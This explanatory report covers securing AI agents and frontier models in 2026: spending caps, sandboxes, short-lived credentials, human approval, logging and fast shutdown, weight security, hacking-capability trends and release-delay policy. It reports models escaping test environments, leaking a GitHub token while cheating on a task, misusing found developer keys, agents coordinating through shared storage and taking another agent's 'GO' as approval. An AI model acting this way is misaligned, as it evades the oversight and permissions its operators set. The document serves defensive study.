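An agent's answer takes on the privacy labels of everything the agent has read. If an agent reads a public refund policy and a customer's private address, its answer counts as private even if it mentions only the policy. After enough steps, nearly everything has every label, and the labels no longer help. CaMeL reduces this problem by separating the plan from the data, but makes the agent somewhat less useful. Researchers suggest measuring how much each input affects the answer, for instance by removing one input and running the model again, but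 nobody has yet made this reliable.

### A refund agent with and without limits

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints and issue refunds. The agent can read all 200,000 customer records, and its refund tool can pay any amount to any card from an account containing $3 million. If a message misleads the agent, the shop could lose all the money in the account and leak every record.

Now suppose the customer has to log in first, and ordinary software uses the login to fetch that customer's record. The agent can't open anyone else's. The refund tool pays only the card used for the purchase and stops when the customer's refunds reach $100 in a month. If someone misleads the agent in one conversation, the shop can lose at most $100 and expose at most one record.

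An attacker with 500 accounts could still take $50,000. The shop could limit automatic refunds to $5,000 a day across all customers and have staff approve any further refunds by hand. The attacker would then need at least ten days to take $50,000, which gives staff time to notice. But a malicious customer could use up the limit early in the day and leave honest customers waiting.

The limits also take some staff time. If the shop gets 200 refund requests a day and 4% exceed the cap, staff have to review eight, which takes 40 minutes a day at five minutes each.

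Improving the model alone still leaves the shop exposed to large losses. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against a better model, but each success empties the $3 million account. Without limits, each attempt costs the shop $3,000 on average (0.001 × $3 million). With the limits, the shop loses at most $100 per account per month, even if every attempt succeeds.

A cap on refunds works only if the refund software enforces it, since a customer may persuade the model to ignore a limit that appears only in its prompt.

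### Isolated environments and closed networks

A sandbox protects against both planted instructions and an agent's own bad decisions. It takes extra computing power and setup, and it may leave the agent without a file or tool it needs.

Some agents don't use isolation unless the user sets it up. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested attacks on several existing agents and found at least one serious weakness in each. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and was vulnerable to every attack that exploits this. IronClaw was vulnerable to only seven attacks, which the paper attributes to its more careful design and fewer features. When an agent did not isolate users' sessions from each other, the researchers could easily read other users' sessions. The underlying models offered little protection, since every model tested carried out most attacks without objecting.

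A network closed by default blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. This makes it harder for an agent to leak data or attack outsiders, but it also stops the agent from looking things up or installing software. Developers therefore add exceptions, each of which could provide a route for leaks or attacks.

The software-installation service in the Hugging Face incident was one such exception. OpenAI's agents got it to make other requests for them, so complete mediation failed. Separate runs could also write to the service's storage, which the agents used to communicate. The security of a closed network therefore depends on the services it allows.

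### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Many of the passwords and keys that programs use stay valid for months and give access to everything in an account. A safer system creates a temporary credential for each task. In the refund example, the credential might open one customer's record for ten minutes. A thief could do little with it before it expired.

At Binance, the attackers used an engineer's deployment token to steal the money nine days after they had used the internal AI tool. A token that expired within hours might have stopped them, unless they could have obtained a new one.

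Developers can also keep keys where the agent can't read them. Software outside the sandbox adds the key to each approved request, so the agent can use a service without being able to leak the key. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now expects outside evaluators to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

Leaked keys are a problem with agents. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to access US Census Bureau data.

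A company that uses temporary credentials has to run a service that issues them, and every task stops if that service fails. An agent can still misuse a valid credential during its task, so the refund tool also needs a cap.

### Human approval for actions that can't be undone

Deleting a database, publishing software and sending money can be difficult or impossible to reverse, so a system can require a person to approve them first. The reviewer can catch actions caused by planted instructions or mistakes. The approval has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission, but software waiting for an authorised person's approval would have ignored that message.

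Requests for approval take time, and people may stop reading them carefully. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the relevant tool or let the agent run automatically. The researchers who reviewed that attack don't recommend asking users to confirm every web page, because many would lack the expertise or patience.

Professional reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. Human approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and easy to understand. A person can check eight refund requests a day more carefully than several hundred technical commands.

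### Logs and fast shutdown

An agent that can edit its own log could delete the evidence of what it did. The software that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log and store it on a separate system that the agent can't change. The log helps a company find out what happened and whom to warn, but it takes up storage and some customers object to it.

Someone, or some software, also has to read the logs. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews a random 5% of its runs, it has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of six bad ones (1 − 0.95⁶). Reviewing every run would cost more, but the company would no longer miss bad runs because they weren't in the sample.

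Detection achieves little if nobody can stop the agent. On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

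OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system of the same name. It connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. Stopping them is safer than letting them continue, but it means that a fault in Control Room alone could interrupt research.

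If the system had worked this way in September, and the person had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have passed before the decision to halt, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt.

If 1,200 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds. Stopping the agents can't undo those actions, so fast shutdown works best alongside limits on what each action can do.

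### Supplier checks and rapid patching

A company's own controls don't help if a supplier leaves a connection open, as happened in Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Evaluators should confirm before each test that the sandbox is closed, state which systems the model may attack, and monitor the test as it runs. If the model goes outside those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the test.

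Anthropic also wants evaluators to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access. They should check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for workarounds when it can't. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the latter may be false.

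These practices address the causes of the earlier incidents, but a supplier's commitment to them doesn't show that it follows them. An audit, in which someone other than the supplier inspects the environment, could check this. Audits take time and money, and small suppliers may struggle to afford them. They can also miss a mistake that someone makes the following week, which is a good reason to check the sandbox before every evaluation.

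Software suppliers also need to repair known flaws quickly. On June 10, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly while deferring less serious ones. This approach replaced deadlines based on severity scores. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA linked the order to the growing number of flaws found with AI and the shrinking time to repair them.

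The deadline depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The security company Tenable describes the resulting schedule as a table with 16 levels. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. They have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the schedule.

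FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires companies to adopt matching rules by the same date, so the order affects some suppliers as well as agencies. CISA cannot require most private AI customers to do the same, but encourages them to.

Three days leaves little time to test a repair, and a faulty repair can take a service offline. Deferring less serious flaws gives staff more time for the urgent ones. But the deadline can't help when no repair exists, so it wouldn't have closed the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in July.

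### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, before the incidents became public. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. But Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

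After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox tooling. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, but they had not compromised any outside system by doing so.

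Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. It modified this version to avoid encouraging evasion, since a model in training may learn to hide bad behaviour if doing so earns it a better score. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

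OpenAI made a similar change that month and now trains its most advanced models offline, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

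If a model is trained offline but will later browse the web or install software, the developer has to provide realistic copies of websites and software for it to practise on. Those copies may be out of date or leave out problems that occur on real websites.

OpenAI also wants every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to have structured safety documentation before it can continue. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities can bring unexpected behaviour.

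Some critics doubt that any containment will hold against a sufficiently capable agent, which could find flaws in the software meant to confine it. The researchers behind the five principles accept that good containment is hard to build, but argue that the Hugging Face incident came from incomplete protections and doesn't prove containment impossible. They also point out that people can read explicit rules, check them against a specification, and tighten them without weakening earlier restrictions, while retraining a model offers no such assurance.

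That argument assumes that the software enforces the rules correctly, and OpenAI's tests show how difficult this is. The company used its strongest models to attack its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), reach the internet, and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training, but a stronger model may find other flaws.

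These changes apply mainly to the companies' own research. A business that gives an agent access to its mailboxes or payment systems still has to set its own limits.

### Protecting the model weights

None of these limits would stop a thief who copied the weights and ran the model elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report published by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers each should be able to stop.

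| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
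| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and setting up programmes to detect dishonest insiders. These measures slow down researchers, who use the weights every day.

A developer can also limit how fast data can leave, which slows theft because model weights are so large. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. The slower rate gives the developer more time to notice, although it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

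Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. The protections roughly correspond to RAND's level 3, but Anthropic's standard doesn't match RAND's levels exactly.

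By April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It responded in part by cutting the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Anthropic says most teams had met their security goals by early summer, but its August account doesn't give a RAND security level.

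Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety framework. In 2025, it recommended level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for when models reach those abilities, and they don't show what protection the company has achieved.

Governments have set more general requirements. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, but the code doesn't require a particular RAND level. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the EU's AI Act covers. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

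RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how close any of them has come to level 5 since then.

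## Is capability growing faster than protection, and can releases wait?

AI companies strengthened their defences during 2026, but their models improved too. It is hard to say whether protection is keeping up, because researchers can measure fairly well what models can do, but they have no single measure of how well anyone is protected against them.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI tracks models' hacking ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Its staff set self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results across all the tasks, AISI works out the length at which the model would succeed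 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. If the doubling time is *d* months, the time horizon grows each year by a factor of:

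2^(12 / *d*)

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | About 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | About 5.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | About 5.3 to 7.6 times |
| METR, for software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | About 7.2 times |

A 16-minute time horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower AISI rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

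Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Yet within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks rated at eight hours or more. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend, and six long tasks are too few to settle it. None of the tasks is longer than 12 hours, so the test can no longer show where the strongest models start to fail.

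AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so its results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The 4.7-month figure still seems to be the newest doubling time AISI has published. AISI's more recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*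 (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show roughly what someone could do with stolen weights or a jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact, not what the public could do with the finished products. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more damage, since a break-in that takes an expert eight hours may be no worse than one that takes four.

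### Exploiting flaws and finding them

A time horizon combines several skills that may improve at different rates. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

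It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of severe flaws on public record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had just given its members up to $100 million of credits to search with, so the increase could come from more searching rather than a better model.

Some evidence suggests that earlier models could already find many of these flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. These could still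 help defenders a lot, because people have to check what the model reports.

The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders gain most from finding flaws, which they can then repair, although they also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

### Why protection has no doubling time

Nobody has a sound way to combine measurements of different kinds of protection. Testers measure resistance to jailbreaks in hours of expert work, software teams measure patching in days, and an auditor checking a supplier may record only whether a network connection was closed.

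Relying on just one of the measures can be misleading. Jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier, which is equivalent to a doubling about every five weeks. By that measure, protection would be growing far faster than hacking ability, but it doesn't cover stolen passwords or unpatched servers.

An average would also mislead, because attackers choose the easiest route. Suppose a criminal could get what he wants by jailbreaking a model for $10,000, breaking into a supplier for $5,000, or exploiting an old flaw for $2,000. If the developer makes the jailbreak 40 times as expensive, the average cost of the three routes rises from about $5,700 to about $136,000, but the criminal still pays $2,000.

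Protection can improve while the danger grows, if attackers cut their time by more days than defenders do. Suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and a company takes 30 days to install the patch. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company cuts its own to 14, the company patches more than twice as fast but is exposed for 13 days. Regulators have shortened patch deadlines for this reason.

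### Which versions of the claim hold up

There is strong evidence that models' hacking ability is growing quickly, with doubling times of months. The evidence also supports the claim that many organisations base their security on assumptions that go out of date before anyone revises them. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that such assumptions can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

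When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that about a month later, GPT-5.5 completed the cyber test The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. The scores were close partly because an earlier version of Mythos Preview was tested. A later version completed six of ten runs, but the gap was still smaller than the forecast implied.

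The best safeguards are much harder to break than they were a year ago, but nobody has the data to tell whether protection as a whole is falling behind capability. AISI also cautions that its tests don't show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

A company can answer the smaller question of whether its own safeguards are good enough for its next model. In November, Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were not good enough.

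### Anthropic's two delays

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers should slow down. He wrote that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

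In the other delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for a future model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, or how well a model acts in line with human values and intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The six weeks apply only to training, and the release pause lasts until the classifiers improve, although Johnson's article treats the two delays as one.

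The pause is good evidence that one company's safeguards had fallen behind its models, since a company has little commercial reason to announce that its classifiers are too weak. This can happen without the classifiers getting worse. A more capable model can do more harm when a request gets through, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. Anthropic sets the standard itself, and outsiders can't easily tell how far short the classifiers fell.

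The announcement doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), although other news may have contributed.

### What six weeks can buy

On AISI's trend, the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by about 23% in six weeks. That might suggest the training delay holds back a modest but useful amount of progress. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

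The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, with help from its existing models, and use whatever they learn when the run starts in January. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speed-up came from AI.

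A rule that applies to every new model would have more effect. Anthropic says that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland projects that keeping to this wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

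Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies repeatedly, but it is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", which his proposals wouldn't provide.

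Both analyses rely on the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also says his waiting-period figures are very uncertain. The two-to-three-day estimate leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If its security staff spend the six weeks making the weights harder to steal, the next model will be better protected even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The delay's value therefore depends more on how much of that work they finish than on how long it lasts.

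### Would waiting only help competitors?

Anthropic used to make this objection. Early in 2026 it dropped a binding pledge to pause training under certain conditions. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company will still sometimes wait voluntarily, as it did in the November delays, but nothing now obliges it to.

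The objection has some merit. Ortutay reports Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If one company holds back a model for three months, a rival may release something similar first, perhaps with weaker filters. Attackers would then have similar capabilities anyway, and the company that waited would have lost customers to a less careful one.

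Amodei replies that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. He also wants laws that would bind every US developer, which would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. On China, he argues that the United States has other ways to slow its rivals and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

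Mowshowitz, who writes about the industry, accepts the argument about China but doubts the rest. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this pushes others to race as well. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead. Amodei considers a pause both "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

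For misuse, a short wait needs less justification than these positions suggest. Another month's work on a classifier can help even if alignment remains unsolved. The competitive disadvantage is also limited if rivals face the same problem, and OpenAI had delayed its own Astra model in August over its hacking abilities. Waiting does little good, however, once a comparable open-weight model is available.

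### Government testing before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to let the US government test their models before public release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

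Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model. The law firm Pillsbury says this access comes before release to "other trusted partners", while King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* says it comes before public release. The difference could matter for a model like Mythos Preview, which was released only to selected partners.

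An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days (TechTarget, *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*). Trump rejected a draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, considers the voluntary version a workable start.

The order may have added little. The Commerce Department already had voluntary agreements to test models, and the order gives no specifics on safety testing, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part. The White House defends the order by saying it isn't overseeing models at all, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

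The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to act on the order, so the framework was probably not ready. A 30-day review might have found the technique that Amazon's researchers found within three days of launch. Anthropic and the government would still have had to agree on how serious it was, but they could have argued about it before customers depended on the model.

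Testing before release has gaps even when everyone cooperates. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before its launch and later received a newer one, which did better and completed a second cyber range that no model had solved. A government that tests an early version may therefore approve a weaker model than the one customers get. A review tied to release also comes too late for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

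### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants a law that covers training and internal use as well as release. The table compares its main terms with the executive order.

| | June 2026 executive order | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | No | Yes, for frontier models |
| Who tests? | Federal agencies | Government agencies or outside organisations that they license |
| What happens before release? | Up to 30 days' government access | Risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and evaluators working inside each company |
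| Can the government block a model? | The order adds no such power | Yes, including training and internal use |

His proposal also includes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules.

Some opponents see this as an attempt by big companies to write rules that suit them. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argued after Amodei's first essay in September that the companies have no need to capture rules they created themselves. Anthropic could certainly afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could.

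But several details of the plan don't fit this explanation well. Amodei argues against a single national law that overrides the states and against a shield from lawsuits, both of which a company seeking protection would normally want. Most start-ups would not have to follow the rules, which would apply to frontier developers. The government could also use its blocking power against Anthropic, as it used export controls in June. The risk of capture depends more on who sets the thresholds and licenses the testers, which Congress would have to decide.

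Sacks disputes the need for regulation. In September he said that ensuring safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Anthropic's pause gives his view some support, since no law required it. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because another company may judge its own filters more generously.

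The hardest part of the plan to carry out is Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". An official applying this rule would have to decide how much protection corresponds to a given ability, and the two have no common unit. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

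Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check a cap without judging whether any classifier was good enough, but the cap would restrict careful and careless companies alike. Amodei prefers blocking releases because it gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards. A regulator could make Amodei's rule easier to apply by starting with narrow tests, such as whether a specialist team can find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. That test would cover only one route to misuse, but the regulator and the developer would both know in advance what was required to pass.
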